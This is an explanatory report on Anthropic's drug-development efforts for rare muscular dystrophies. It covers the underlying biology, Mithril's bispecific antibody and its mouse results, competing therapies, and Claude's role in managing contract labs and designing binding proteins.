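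Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with much more data in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They took more than 29,000 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programs and checked them against catalogs of human genetic findings. They counted a pair as supported if the catalogs linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. About 7% of the pairs had this support. Supported pairs that entered human trials were 2.6 times as likely to end in an approved drug as unsupported ones. When the evidence came from a catalog of inherited disorders, most of which have a single genetic cause, they were 3.7 times as likely.

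In the earlier rare disease example, multiplying the chance of success by 2.6 would raise the expected value of sales from about $50 million to about $129 million per candidate. Spending would also rise, because more candidates would reach expensive trials, but it would have to rise by more than 70% to cancel the gain.

The figures don't apply directly to Anthropic's programs. They compare programs that had already entered human trials, so most of the benefit would come after the preclinical stage, where Anthropic plans to concentrate. The supported drugs also act on the product of the linked gene, whereas Mithril's antibodies are meant to bridge muscle cells and the material around them, replacing a connection that the patients lack. The genetics clearly shows that losing this connection causes the disease, but it is much weaker evidence that an artificial bridge will restore the connection,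 and the 3.7 figure does not measure whether it will.

Genetic diseases also have this advantage whether or not companies neglect them. Drug companies know these figures too, and they have pursued single-gene diseases with enough patients, such as cystic fibrosis. Clearer biology is therefore a reason to choose a disease like LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy over another neglected disease with unknown causes, but not a reason to choose neglected diseases over profitable ones. Anthropic's executives did not give clearer biology as a reason in the reported accounts of the June event, although they may well have had it in mind.

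None of this applies to infectious tropical diseases. A drug against sleeping sickness acts on a protein of the parasite, and studies of inherited human disease can't show which protein to target. Human genetics only occasionally helps with infections. For example, people who inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene are highly resistant to most strains of HIV, and that discovery led to the drug maraviroc.

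Tropical diseases may be no worse a bet scientifically. Scientists can often test a target well by disabling its gene in a parasite or bacterium and seeing in a dish whether the organism dies. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report from the trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization, found that 7.9% of all drug programs entering phase 1 ended in approval, compared with 13.2% for infectious diseases and 17.0% for rare diseases. Infectious disease programs did better than average without much help from human genetics, though few of those infections were tropical. Rare disease drugs also benefit from smaller trials and more flexible regulators.

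### The mission, and the industry's image

Anthropic describes its mission as developing powerful AI in a way that benefits the world, and Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the life sciences offer "by far" the biggest opportunity to do so. That explains the company's interest in medicine but not its choice of diseases, since a company that ranked diseases by the number of people they harm would be very unlikely to start with two rare muscular dystrophies.

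The company came closer to an argument for neglected diseases in July, when it announced its grants for rare disease research. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes it as writing that the grants would extend AI's benefits to areas that "might not emerge naturally through market forces". This argument is sound but limited. Patients gain more from a treatment that nobody else would have developed than from one that a drug company would have developed anyway, which Anthropic's work would bring forward by a few years at most. The argument applies at least as strongly to tropical diseases, which did worse than the rare disease in the worked examples.

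Outsiders suspect that reputation is a motive. Bettelheim (2026), in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash*, suggests that AI companies would rather be known for curing diseases than for raising electricity bills. One of the people who spoke anonymously to Reuters made a similar claim about Anthropic, saying the company hopes to make progress on neglected diseases before its staff and the public stop believing that AI's benefits justify its dangers and the lost jobs.

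The claim that Anthropic chose neglected diseases to improve its image is hard to test, but the timing fits it poorly. Even if all goes well, the first drug would not reach patients until the 2030s, so the programs would be a slow way to win over a worried public. A company that mainly wanted attention could also have picked a better-known disease. But an announcement brings good publicity years before any result, and few people will object to research on fatal muscle diseases in children. The wish for a better image probably makes the programs easier to justify inside the company, but there is little evidence that it determined which diseases Anthropic chose.

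Reuters also reports a personal motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure appeared. That may explain some of the urgency about medicine, but because a cure did arrive, it supports developing cures faster more than choosing diseases that nobody is trying to cure.

### The demonstration with 100 diseases

In the June demonstration, Claude took under an hour to flag 32 of 100 rare genetic diseases for computational screening. This looked like a way of choosing diseases, but The Decoder gives no criteria for the selection.

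In computational screening, a program tests how well thousands or millions of virtual compounds would fit a protein's three-dimensional shape. Chemists then make or buy the best few and test them in the laboratory. To decide whether a disease is ready for screening, a reviewer would want to know which gene is at fault, what its protein does, whether the protein's shape is known, and whether that shape has a pocket where a small molecule could sit. It would also help to know whether the fault makes the protein too active, which a drug can often block, or leaves it missing, which is harder to fix. Most of this information is in public databases or published papers. Claude can search them much faster than a person can, and reviewing 100 diseases in an hour would leave about 36 seconds for each.

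The same review could sort diseases by the number of known patients, whether a suitable mouse model exists, or how many companies are already working on them. The reports don't show whether Anthropic used any of these criteria. If it didn't, the 32 are diseases that suit a particular computer method, and there is no particular reason to think they are neglected or promising.

A review of this kind can't show whether a drug that fits the protein would help a patient. The damage may happen before birth, or the drug may not reach the right tissue. Often nobody has done the experiment that would settle the matter, so Claude can't look up the answer. This problem is worst for the most neglected diseases, which have the fewest papers, and a disease could fail the review simply because scientists have ignored it.

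The method can also reject diseases that another kind of drug could treat. If a protein is missing, a small molecule has nothing to bind to, but a gene therapy or an antibody might still work. LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, in which a protein outside the muscle cells is missing or damaged, could easily have failed a screen for small molecules. Nobody has reported whether it was among the 100.

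Checking Claude's selections would take years, since the real test is whether the diseases it flagged yield drugs more often than the others. A quicker check would be to give a model only what scientists knew in, say, 2010 and see whether it picks the diseases that have since gained treatments. That is difficult with Claude, which was trained on later papers and may recall the answers instead of predicting them.

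Anthropic's partners have tried Claude on something closer to a real decision. Pleiades, a drug company being set up by the investment firm The Column Group, has built a tool on Claude for judging drug targets and applied it to 45 target-disease pairs, according to 龙. Kauderer-Abrams told pharmaphorum that Claude was starting to help choose targets and recommend whether programs should continue. Neither report includes evidence on how good those judgments are.

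### How Anthropic came by its first two diseases

Anthropic acquired its first two programs by buying Mithril in July, as the Chinese technology site DoNews notes, rather than by choosing from the 32 flagged diseases. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, had started both programs before the purchase.

Anthropic may have settled on neglected diseases first and then looked for a company that fitted. But the purchase came soon after the announcement, and buying a company usually takes more than a few weeks, so Anthropic may already have been talking to Tranbarger in June and described a category it knew Mithril would fit. Anthropic has not said which happened. In either case, it chose which company to buy, and that choice determined the diseases.

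Mithril had other attractions. Tranbarger ran it almost alone, using Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, track contracts and plan experiments. DoNews suggests, convincingly, that this way of working may have been part of what Anthropic wanted. Mithril was a small working example of Kauderer-Abrams's prediction that a few people with AI agents could run many programs, and a good advertisement for Claude. Anthropic could have learned just as much from a company with the same methods and a drug for a common disease, but buying one would have upset customers.

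That seems the most likely explanation for the choice. Anthropic wanted to learn, so it wanted a program and someone who could run it. It also did not want to compete, which ruled out most of the programs on the market but not Mithril's.

Mithril also shows that commercial neglect is a matter of degree. Atlas Venture, which funds young biotechnology companies, had invested in it. Such firms expect a return, so at least one professional investor thought treatments for these two diseases were worth funding early. The diseases may still not attract a large drug company, but they differ from sleeping sickness, where no plausible price would repay an investor.

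Anthropic has not named a tropical disease, though many people who heard the word "neglected" in June would have thought of the World Health Organization's list of neglected tropical diseases. Its two programs are for rare inherited conditions, its July grants are for rare genetic diseases, and the partner projects it described in October include cancer and food allergy.

Unless Anthropic buys Tranbarger's next projects too, they will be the first for which it has picked the diseases itself.

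## The first two diseases and the antibodies meant to treat them

The two diseases that came with Mithril have different genetic causes but damage muscle in much the same way. In both, muscle cells lose their attachment to the material around them and tear when the muscle contracts. Mithril's proposed treatment is a bispecific antibody, which is engineered so that its two arms bind different molecules. One arm attaches to the muscle cell and the other to the surrounding material, which should replace the lost connection.

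### How a muscle cell holds on to its surroundings

A muscle fiber is one long cell inside a thin membrane. Each contraction strains the membrane, which would tear easily without support. The support comes from a chain of molecules that runs from the fiber's inner skeleton, through the membrane, to a tough sheet of protein outside called the basement membrane. From the inside out, the links are:

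1. Actin filaments, which form part of the cell's inner skeleton.
2. Dystrophin, a long protein just under the membrane. One end binds actin and the other binds β-dystroglycan.
3. β-dystroglycan, which crosses the membrane.
4. α-dystroglycan, which sits on the outer surface, attached to β-dystroglycan. The cell makes the two as a single protein and then cuts it.
5. Matriglycan, a sugar chain on α-dystroglycan. It consists of two sugars, xylose and glucuronic acid, in a long repeating pattern.
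6. Laminin-211, a cross-shaped protein in the basement membrane. It has three chains, α2, β1 and γ1, which give it its number. The α2 chain binds matriglycan.
7. Other laminin molecules, collagen and further proteins, which join with laminin-211 to form the sheet.

Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2024), who worked at Pfizer, describe most of this chain in *Metabolic Engineering of Glycofusion Bispecific Antibodies for α-Dystroglycanopathies*. Their own attempt at an antibody bridge is described below.

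Dystrophin, the dystroglycans and several neighboring proteins make up the dystrophin-glycoprotein complex (DGC). In *Dancing with the DGC* (2025), Cody Tranbarger, who founded Mithril that year, reported that two research groups had just worked out the near-atomic structure of the whole complex, from mouse and rabbit muscle. The structures showed that three of the proteins called sarcoglycans, which biologists had thought sat at the edge of the complex, form a central tower that steadies both dystroglycan and dystrophin. They also showed how more than 110 known mutations weaken the complex. Mithril's antibodies act outside the cell, where the complex meets the basement membrane, and Tranbarger suggested that the new structural knowledge might lead to treatments of this kind.

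A break at any point in the chain can cause muscular dystrophy. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the best-known form, lack dystrophin. People with an α-dystroglycanopathy have too little matriglycan, and people with LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy lack a working α2 chain in their laminin. In each case, contractions damage the membrane and fibers die. The muscle grows new fibers for a while, but inflammation sets in and scar tissue gradually replaces muscle.

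### LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy

A child gets this disease by inheriting a faulty copy of the LAMA2 gene from each parent. Most patients make little or no α2 chain. *Dual transgene amelioration of Lama2-null muscular dystrophy* reports that the disease accounts for up to 30% of cases of congenital muscular dystrophy, the group of muscular dystrophies that begin at or near birth.

Severely affected babies are floppy from birth. They typically never learn to walk, and many die in childhood or adolescence when their breathing muscles fail. Patients who make some working α2 chain do better. They may walk, and doctors sometimes diagnose them only as adults.

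The disease also affects nerves, because laminin-211 helps the cells that wrap nerve fibers in insulation. Patients can have poorly insulated nerves as well as weak muscles, so a drug that repairs only muscle leaves part of the weakness in place.

Nobody has a good count of patients. Estimates based on how many people in genetic databases carry one faulty copy of the gene put the rate at roughly eight affected births per million, which would be about 30 babies a year in the United States. If they lived for 20 years on average, about 600 Americans would have the disease at any one time.

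No approved drug treats the cause. Doctors and therapists can stretch stiff joints, fit braces, operate on curved spines, feed children through a tube and support their breathing with a ventilator. This care can add years to a child's life, but the muscles keep weakening.

Patients' muscles partly make up for the missing protein by producing more of another laminin, which has an α4 chain instead of α2. This substitute binds poorly to α-dystroglycan, so it doesn't anchor the cell well, and it can't join with other laminins to form a proper sheet. Several experimental treatments try to correct one or both defects.

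### The α-dystroglycanopathies

This group of diseases has many genetic causes. Cells need a series of enzymes to build matriglycan and attach it to α-dystroglycan, and a fault in the gene for any of them can leave the chain short or missing. *Pharmacotherapeutic Approaches to Treatment of Muscular Dystrophies* lists eight such genes, and researchers have found others. In rare cases the fault is in the gene for dystroglycan itself. Patients inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent, as in LAMA2 disease.

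The severity varies widely. Babies with Walker-Warburg syndrome, the worst form, have malformed brains and eyes as well as weak muscles, and most die before age three. Fukuyama muscular dystrophy, which occurs mainly in Japan, also affects the brain, and patients often die at around 20. The limb-girdle forms are milder and mostly weaken the muscles around the hips and shoulders.

The best-studied limb-girdle form is type 2I, also called R9, which is caused by faults in the FKRP gene. According to Ciccone (2026), in *FDA Approves BBP-418 as First Treatment*, people with two copies of the most common mutation, L276I, typically develop symptoms in late childhood. As adults, about 25% lose the ability to walk unaided, 10% need help breathing and 30% develop heart muscle disease. Other FKRP mutations cause more severe disease, with heart problems in about 60% of patients and respiratory failure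 by age 30 in nearly all.

About 2,000 to 3,000 people in the United States and 4,000 to 5,000 in Europe have this form, according to Goodlede's *FDA approves first drug to treat limb-girdle muscular dystrophy* (2026), which summarizes a STAT report. The severe congenital forms are much rarer, and counts are unreliable because many affected infants die before anyone identifies the gene.

Until November 2026, care for all these patients was supportive, much as in LAMA2 disease, with heart drugs for those who needed them. Type 2I now has an approved drug.

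### An antibody as a bridge

Antibodies are Y-shaped proteins. Both arms usually bind the same molecule, but in a bispecific antibody each arm binds a different one. 凤凰网 describes Mithril's as binding the muscle cell and the supporting structure around it at the same time. It does not name the two molecules, though the biology of each disease narrows down the possibilities.

In an α-dystroglycanopathy, only the sugar chain is missing. The dystroglycan proteins are still on the cell, and laminin-211 is still in the basement membrane. An antibody with one arm that binds β-dystroglycan and another that binds laminin-211 would therefore connect them without the sugar chain. It would also work regardless of which gene was at fault, a big advantage because these diseases have so many causes that a separate gene therapy for each would have very few patients.

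In LAMA2 disease, an antibody arm made to bind the α2 chain would have no target, so the antibody would have to bind something patients still have, such as the substitute laminin or another protein in the basement membrane. The substitute contains the same β1 and γ1 chains as laminin-211, so an antibody that binds one of those chains could in principle treat both diseases.

The idea predates Mithril. Cheng and Zhu (2017) reported testing antibodies that bind laminin-211 and β-dystroglycan in mice with a fault in Large, one of the genes for making matriglycan. Treated mice gripped harder and hung from a wire longer. To measure damage directly, the researchers exercised the mice and used a blue dye that enters muscle fibers only through torn membranes. Less dye got in at higher antibody doses. This is useful evidence because a drug that improved strength in some other way would not necessarily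 keep the dye out.

Others had already shown that a bridge of this kind could work in a related disease, which may partly explain how Mithril got from an idea to mouse results in less than 18 months.

Cheng and Zhu proposed their antibodies only for the forms that don't affect the brain. Antibodies barely pass from the blood into the brain, and in the severe forms the brain develops abnormally before birth, so a drug given later couldn't correct it.

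In Pfizer's version, Zhong and colleagues replaced one of the binding arms with the part of α-dystroglycan that carries the sugar chain matriglycan, and fused it to an antibody against β-dystroglycan. The antibody would attach to the cell, and matriglycan would bind laminin as it does in healthy muscle.

The protein was difficult to make. The cells produced about 12 milligrams per liter, but it carried so little matriglycan that it hardly bound laminin. When the researchers changed the procedure and fed the cells uridine, galactose and manganese, the protein bound laminin strongly, but the yield fell to about 1 milligram per liter. Manganese was critical. At that yield, a single dose for a 20-kilogram child would take 200 liters of culture, assuming 10 milligrams per kilogram, a plausible antibody dose. Developers can usually raise yields a great deal, and an antibody that binds laminin with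 an ordinary arm doesn't need matriglycan.

Delivery and strength are also problems for any antibody bridge. Antibodies are large, and enough of them must leave the blood and enter the narrow space around each muscle fiber. The bridge must then hold while the muscle contracts. In healthy muscle, a long matriglycan chain gives laminin many places to bind, but an antibody has only one binding site at each end.

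Too much antibody can also prevent bridges from forming. At very high doses, one antibody may occupy a site on the cell while another occupies the matching site on the laminin, so neither connects the two. Developers have to find a dose that makes many bridges without reaching that point. They also have to check other organs, because dystroglycan and laminin occur in the kidneys, nerves and elsewhere.

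A more basic doubt about the antibody for LAMA2 disease is that it may correct only one of the substitute laminin's two defects. *Linker Protein Repair of LAMA2 Dystrophic Neuromuscular Basement Membranes* describes two artificial proteins that correct both. Miniagrin makes laminin bind α-dystroglycan better, and αLNNd lets laminins join into a sheet. An antibody that ties the cell to laminin does much the same job as miniagrin, but there is no obvious reason why it would also help laminins join. If it doesn't, it would attach the cell firmly to a weak sheet, which should help less than attaching it to a strong one.

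### Gene therapy and other repairs

Gene therapy is meant to make a patient's cells produce a useful protein. Most gene therapies for muscle deliver the instructions for that protein using adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus whose own genes scientists have removed to make room. AAV can carry about 4,700 letters of DNA, but the instructions for the laminin α2 chain take up about 9,400.

Researchers have found several ways around this, including delivering a small gene for a linker protein. McKee and Yurchenco (2022), in *Amelioration of muscle and nerve pathology of Lama2-related dystrophy*, did this in dy2J mice, which make a defective α2 chain and have a relatively mild disease. Some mice received a gene for the linker αLNNd that was active only in muscle. Others received a shortened version that was active in muscle, nerve and other tissues. Front-leg grip strength improved in both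 groups. In the second group, grip strength in the hind legs and in all four legs together also came close to normal, and the mice no longer had weak, stiff hind legs. The second group also had more of the linker, so the nerves may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that an antibody that repairs only muscle may not be enough.

Another way is to divide the cargo between two viruses. BioWorld's *Dual AAV gene therapy improves LAMA2 muscular dystrophy in mice* (2026) reported success with this in February.

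A third approach is to turn on LAMA1, a gene that patients already have. It encodes a chain similar to α2, called α1, which muscle hardly makes after birth. *Preserved satellite cell pool in a laminin-α2-deficient model of congenital muscular dystrophy* reports that mice without α2, which usually die within weeks, lived for about 1.5 to 2 years when researchers engineered them to make α1. This is the strongest survival result for the disease in mice, but the animals had α1 from the start of life, which no patient can have. Researchers have also injected the finished protein, laminin-111, into another strain, and those mice improved even when treatment began after they were ill.

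Gene size is less of a problem for the α-dystroglycanopathies. The FKRP gene is only about 1,500 letters long and fits easily into AAV. *Congenital disorders of glycosylation*, a patent review, found four patents on delivering FKRP in AAV and one on a bispecific antibody. But this gene therapy would help only patients with faults in FKRP.

The main attraction of gene therapy is that one treatment could last for years, but it is also hard to reverse. The effect may weaken as a child grows and adds muscle, and doctors generally can't give a second dose because patients develop antibodies to the adeno-associated virus (AAV) that delivers the gene. Doses have to be high because muscle makes up a large part of the body, and patients with other muscular dystrophies have died of liver failure after AAV treatment.

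With an antibody, unlike with a gene therapy, doctors can raise the dose, lower it or stop, and the size of the missing gene doesn't matter. But antibodies last only weeks in the blood, so patients would need infusions or injections for life. Some would probably develop an immune response that made the drug less effective. For a first trial in sick children, a treatment that doctors can stop seems the safer choice, although a working gene therapy might eventually be the better medicine.

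### The mouse experiment

Mithril has mouse results only for its LAMA2 program. It gave groups of mice different doses of the antibody and compared them with untreated mice. At the highest dose, grip strength and some measures of muscle force were about twice as high as in the untreated group. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

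The Chinese account that gives these figures does not report how many mice received the highest dose, what the doses were, which strain Mithril used or how long the experiment lasted. The strain matters a lot because half the mice dying would be ordinary in a severe strain over a few months but surprising in dy2J mice.

Suppose both groups had eight mice. Fisher's exact test then shows how easily chance could explain the deaths. If the antibody had no effect and five of the 16 mice were going to die anyway, the deaths could fall in any of 4,368 equally likely combinations. The number that put exactly k deaths in the untreated group is

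C(8, k) × C(8, 5 − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k mice from n. Four deaths among the untreated mice and one among the treated can happen in 70 × 8 = 560 ways, and five and none in 56 ways. The results that favor the untreated mice by as much or more account for another 616. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,232 / 4,368, or about 0.28. A difference at least this large would turn up by luck more than a quarter of the time.

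Even if none of the eight treated mice had died, p would have been about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four deaths among the eight untreated mice and one at the highest dose, the treated group would have needed at least 13 mice to get below that threshold. An experiment would need about 25 to 30 mice in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference as large as the one Mithril saw. Comparing how long each mouse lived, instead of counting deaths, might give a clearer answer from the same mice.

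The deaths don't count against the antibody. They point in the right direction, but eight mice were too few to settle the matter.

The strength results are more persuasive, because every mouse contributes a measurement and the difference was large. If the typical spread around the average was 30% in each group, a doubling of strength with eight mice per group would give a p-value of about 0.002. If Mithril measured strength after the deaths, when four untreated and seven treated mice were left, the p-value would be about 0.005. Mice vary more than that in some strength tests, but the difference would still be hard to attribute to chance.

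If Mithril did test the survivors, the doubling could even understate the benefit, since the weakest untreated mice would probably have died first.

Other explanations are possible. Grip strength depends on how hard a mouse tries and how the experimenter handles it, so the person running the test shouldn't know which mice got the drug. Larger mice also grip harder, and LAMA2 mice are small, so a drug that helped them gain weight would raise the score too. Muscle force is a better measure if the experimenters stimulate the muscle electrically, because the result then doesn't depend on effort. The improvement in force is therefore the best evidence in the experiment. But only some of the force measures doubled, and when a scientist takes many measurements, a few will usually look especially good.

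It would also help to know how strong healthy mice were in the same tests. Treated mice with twice the strength of untreated mice would be close to normal if the untreated mice had half of normal strength, but still very weak if they had a fifth.

On this evidence, the antibody probably makes mice with LAMA2 disease stronger and may help them live longer. Damage measurements like Cheng and Zhu's would show whether it works by protecting the membrane, as Mithril intends.

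### An approved drug for type 2I

On 23 November 2026, less than a month after Anthropic named its two diseases, the FDA approved Welgemda, BridgeBio's drug for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy type 2I. It is the first drug approved for any form of the disease. It came out of research at Atrium Health, a hospital system based in North Carolina.

Welgemda is ribitol, a simple sugar alcohol that patients drink in water twice a day. The FKRP enzyme uses a form of ribitol as a building block for the stem that connects matriglycan to α-dystroglycan. In most type 2I patients, the enzyme works slowly, and giving the cell much more ribitol seems to increase the enzyme's output. The FDA (2026) notes that the mechanism isn't fully known.

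BridgeBio tested ribitol in 112 patients aged 12 to 60, giving the drug to 74 and a placebo to 38. After a year, the amount of α-dystroglycan carrying its sugar chain had risen from 22.7% of the normal level to 44.5% in patients on ribitol, and remained at about 20% in those on placebo. In a 100-meter walk, patients on ribitol were 0.14 meters per second faster than at the start, while those on placebo were 0.12 meters per second slower. Lung capacity improved by about 5 percentage points relative to placebo. Diarrhea was the most common side effect, but it was more frequent in the placebo group. No patient stopped treatment because of side effects.

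This supports the theory behind Mithril's antibodies. The patients had been ill for years and the drug restored less than half of the normal connection, yet they got stronger. An artificial bridge may therefore be useful even if it is imperfect and treatment starts after birth. The evidence is indirect, because ribitol restores the natural connection and an antibody would add a different one. It is also less relevant to LAMA2 disease, where the basement membrane itself is weak.

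The approval complicates the claim that type 2I is neglected, because investors clearly no longer see this rare disease as unprofitable. Gardner (2026) reports in *FDA approves BridgeBio muscular dystrophy drug* that Welgemda costs nearly $1 million a year and that Wall Street analysts expect annual sales of more than $1 billion. In the earlier worked examples, a drug for 3,000 patients lost money at $100,000 a year, and a successful drug had to bring in about $135 million a year after costs to be worth starting. If BridgeBio keeps $800,000 per patient each year after discounts and production costs, it needs about 170 patients to reach $135 million, or roughly one in 15 of those in the United States.

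### How neglected the two diseases are

Several other groups are working on the diseases:

| Disease | Developer | Approach | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-dystroglycanopathy, type 2I | BridgeBio | Ribitol by mouth | Approved November 2026 |
| α-dystroglycanopathy, type 2I | Atamyo Therapeutics; AskBio | FKRP gene therapy | Early human trials |
| α-dystroglycanopathies | Pfizer | Antibody carrying matriglycan | Laboratory work, published 2024 |
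| LAMA2-related | Modalis Therapeutics | Switching on LAMA1 | Mice and monkeys |
| LAMA2-related | University of Basel and SEAL Therapeutics | Gene therapy with linker proteins | Mice |
| LAMA2-related | Rutgers University | Gene therapy with a linker protein | Mice |

Modalis Therapeutics (2024) said that its treatment, MDL-101, had worked well and had lasting effects in a severe mouse strain, and that it had also been tested in adult and young monkeys. Monkey data would put Modalis ahead of Mithril, although company announcements tend to be optimistic. In Technology Networks' *Gene therapy shows promise for fatal childhood muscle disease*, Markus Rüegg says his Basel group's first approach restored muscle function and slowed the disease in mice.

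LAMA2 disease fits Anthropic's description fairly well. It kills children, has no approved treatment, and is being worked on by universities and small companies. But a drug for it might still make money. If there are 600 American patients, as estimated, and 30% of them take the drug, a developer would have to earn $750,000 a year from each treated patient to reach $135 million. A similar number of patients in Europe would halve the amount needed from each. BridgeBio's price suggests that American insurers may be willing to pay such amounts, which would help explain why Atlas Venture invested in Mithril.

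The α-dystroglycanopathies are a more mixed case, because Welgemda is approved for some patients but leaves out many others. The approval covers only people who weigh at least 30 kilograms, which most children don't reach until about nine or ten. The drug relies on an FKRP enzyme that still partly works, so it can't be expected to help patients whose enzyme doesn't work at all. It also isn't approved for the α-dystroglycanopathies caused by faults in other genes. Most of those diseases have no drug and very few patients, so they are fully neglected.

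An antibody might strengthen the muscles of those patients with severe congenital forms, but it couldn't reach the brain and eyes, which are also damaged in many of them. It would best suit patients whose disease is mostly in the muscles, and a large share of them have type 2I. If Anthropic develops the antibody for this group, it will compete with BridgeBio for patients who already have a treatment.

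It could avoid much of that by starting with young children, or with people who have limb-girdle forms caused by other genes. Each of those groups is small, but because the antibody doesn't depend on the gene, one trial could include several of them. The antibody might also help people already taking Welgemda, who on average still have less than half the normal amount of working α-dystroglycan.

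## How the work is done, and with whom

Mithril had no laboratory when it developed its antibodies. Cody Tranbarger, its founder and only full-time employee, paid 11 contract laboratories to run the experiments and had Claude do much of the managing. Tranbarger still leads both programs at Anthropic, which can offer him protein designers, a laboratory and more powerful versions of Claude than most outside customers can use.

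### A company with one employee

Tranbarger came to drug development from finance. According to 凤凰网, he studied biology and economics, worked on funding and mergers for biotechnology companies at Goldman Sachs, and then joined an investment firm. In 2019 he read about Rich Horgan, the founder of Cure Rare Disease, a charity that develops treatments for genetic conditions, some with too few patients to interest drug companies. Tranbarger offered to help and later joined the charity's board. He also worked at Prime Medicine, a gene-editing company, before founding Mithril in 2025 with seed money from Atlas Venture. His interest in rare diseases predates Anthropic's drug programs by several years and probably explains why Mithril worked on such diseases.

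Many small biotechnology companies work without a laboratory, and DNDi does much the same on a larger scale. Working this way takes a lot of administration. In a typical antibody program, one contract laboratory grows cells that produce the antibody, another measures how well it binds, and a third gives it to mice. Before each step, somebody has to agree on the work and the price, ship the samples cold, and put the previous results into a form the next laboratory can use. A company with 11 such suppliers would normally employ several people to do this.

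At Mithril, Claude did most of the work. It sorted contracts, tracked each laboratory's progress, drafted emails, organized data, coordinated handovers between stages and helped plan experiments. Tranbarger decided what to work on, set the plans, judged what the results meant and managed relations between the organizations, with help from part-time scientific advisers. He calls the arrangement a "Pipeline-in-a-Person".

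The division of labor is hardest to see in experiment planning. A plan for a mouse experiment sets the doses, the comparison group and the number of animals, and a weak choice can make the results hard to interpret. Mithril's survival figures had this problem because the number of untreated mice was small. Claude can draft a plan in minutes, but someone who knows the disease still has to find its flaws. In a larger company, several scientists would argue over the plan first, while Mithril had one scientific decision-maker and some part-time advice.

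The savings on staff are fairly small. If a conventional company would have employed ten people at a full cost of $300,000 each per year, employing nine fewer saves about $4 million over 18 months, across two programs. In the worked example of a rare disease, the project fell $25 million short of breaking even. Contract laboratories still charge for their experiments, and a later clinical trial costs the same however few people run the company. This way of working would change which diseases are worth treating only if it also made programs faster or more likely to succeed, or let one person run many of them.

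### The claim of under 18 months

Anthropic says Mithril went from an idea to promising results in mice in less than 18 months. That timeline covers one program, the antibody for LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy. It runs from Tranbarger's idea for the treatment to the first mouse results, well before the formal safety studies.

Anthropic published a technical report on the antibody on 26 October 2026. The report identifies one of the two molecules the antibody connects, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表 6社と共同研究、筋ジストロフィー薬は自社で開発* (日本時事新聞, 2026). One arm binds laminin α4, which patients' muscles produce in place of the missing α2 chain, and the other binds a molecule on the muscle cell. The untreated mice were a proper control because they received the same liquid without the drug.

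The two programs probably can't share a single antibody, because patients with an α-dystroglycanopathy still have normal laminin, and their muscle fibers have much less α4 for an antibody to bind. The arm that binds the muscle cell might work for both diseases, though, and the programs could share tests and suppliers, which would make a second program cheaper than the first.

Finding and improving a drug molecule often takes three to five years and ends with a molecule fit for safety studies. Mithril may not have reached that point after 18 months, because its antibody may still need improving. It is fairer to compare the time from the idea to the first human trial, which usually takes between four and seven years. Anthropic expects Mithril's first trial in late 2028 at the earliest, roughly three and a half years after the idea. That would still be quick, but more than half of that time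 has yet to pass.

One company's experience can't show how much of the speed came from Claude. Tranbarger also had experienced investors and built on Cheng and Zhu's earlier antibody bridge. Claude can't make cells grow or mice age faster, but it can shorten the gaps between experiments, when someone needs to reply about a contract or open a data file. Narasimhan estimates that work of that kind takes up about 40% of development time.

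### Coefficient Bio

Before it bought Mithril, Anthropic acquired a team of protein designers at Coefficient Bio in April 2026, when the company was about eight months old. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reports that two of its founders, Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey, came from Prescient Design, the part of Genentech that designs drugs by computer. Coefficient had no publicly known product or disclosed revenue. A third founder, chief executive Aris Theologis, had worked on the business side of other biotechnology companies, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*.

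Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient, which had fewer than ten employees, or more than $40 million per employee. The investment firm Dimension held about half of Coefficient and reported a 38,513% return, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares*. If that half was worth $200 million, Dimension had invested only about half a million dollars. Anthropic paid so much more than anyone had spent on the company that the price makes sense mainly as a payment for the staff.

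The team joined the division run by Kauderer-Abrams, which sells Claude to drug companies and runs Anthropic's own programs. The team's skills are useful for both. Work on Mithril's antibodies requires people who can judge whether a proposed change to a protein is sensible, and customers want software that proposes such changes.

### Testing Claude's protein designs

Many medicines work by binding to a target, so a natural test of an AI model is whether it can design a protein that binds to a chosen target. Anthropic ran this test with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in August 2026. The models designed minibinders, small proteins whose only function is to attach to a target.

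Claude first chose a spot on the target's surface. It then ran existing specialist programs to propose a shape for the new protein and find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Other programs predicted how the protein and its target would fit together. Claude repeated this cycle to improve the designs, discarded those likely to clump or fail to form, and submitted 30 for each target. The staff gave it about 30,000 tokens of instructions at the start, or over 20,000 words, and then offered no scientific advice. Claude therefore worked largely on its own, though the instructions may have contained a good deal of expert knowledge.

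Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Laboratories commonly test whether two proteins bind by fixing one to a sensor, washing the other over it, and measuring how much sticks and how quickly it comes off. A hit is a design that the laboratory confirms binds to its target, even weakly. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that are hits.

| Model | How it worked | Hit rate |
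|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets together, 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets together, 48 hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Each target separately, 24-hour sessions | 35.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | A later test on 12 targets | Nearly 50% |
| Typical design projects | Designs in a public database | 10–15% |

The first three rows come from the August test, in which 354 of 1,320 designs were hits and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one hit. The fourth comes from *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of a newer pair of models. Two outside organizations again did the laboratory work.

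The later test used fewer targets, and leaving out difficult ones would raise the average. That could explain some of the improvement, but not all of it. Even if Mythos Preview had scored zero on three of its 15 targets, its average over the other 12 would have been about 44%, still below the newer model's result.

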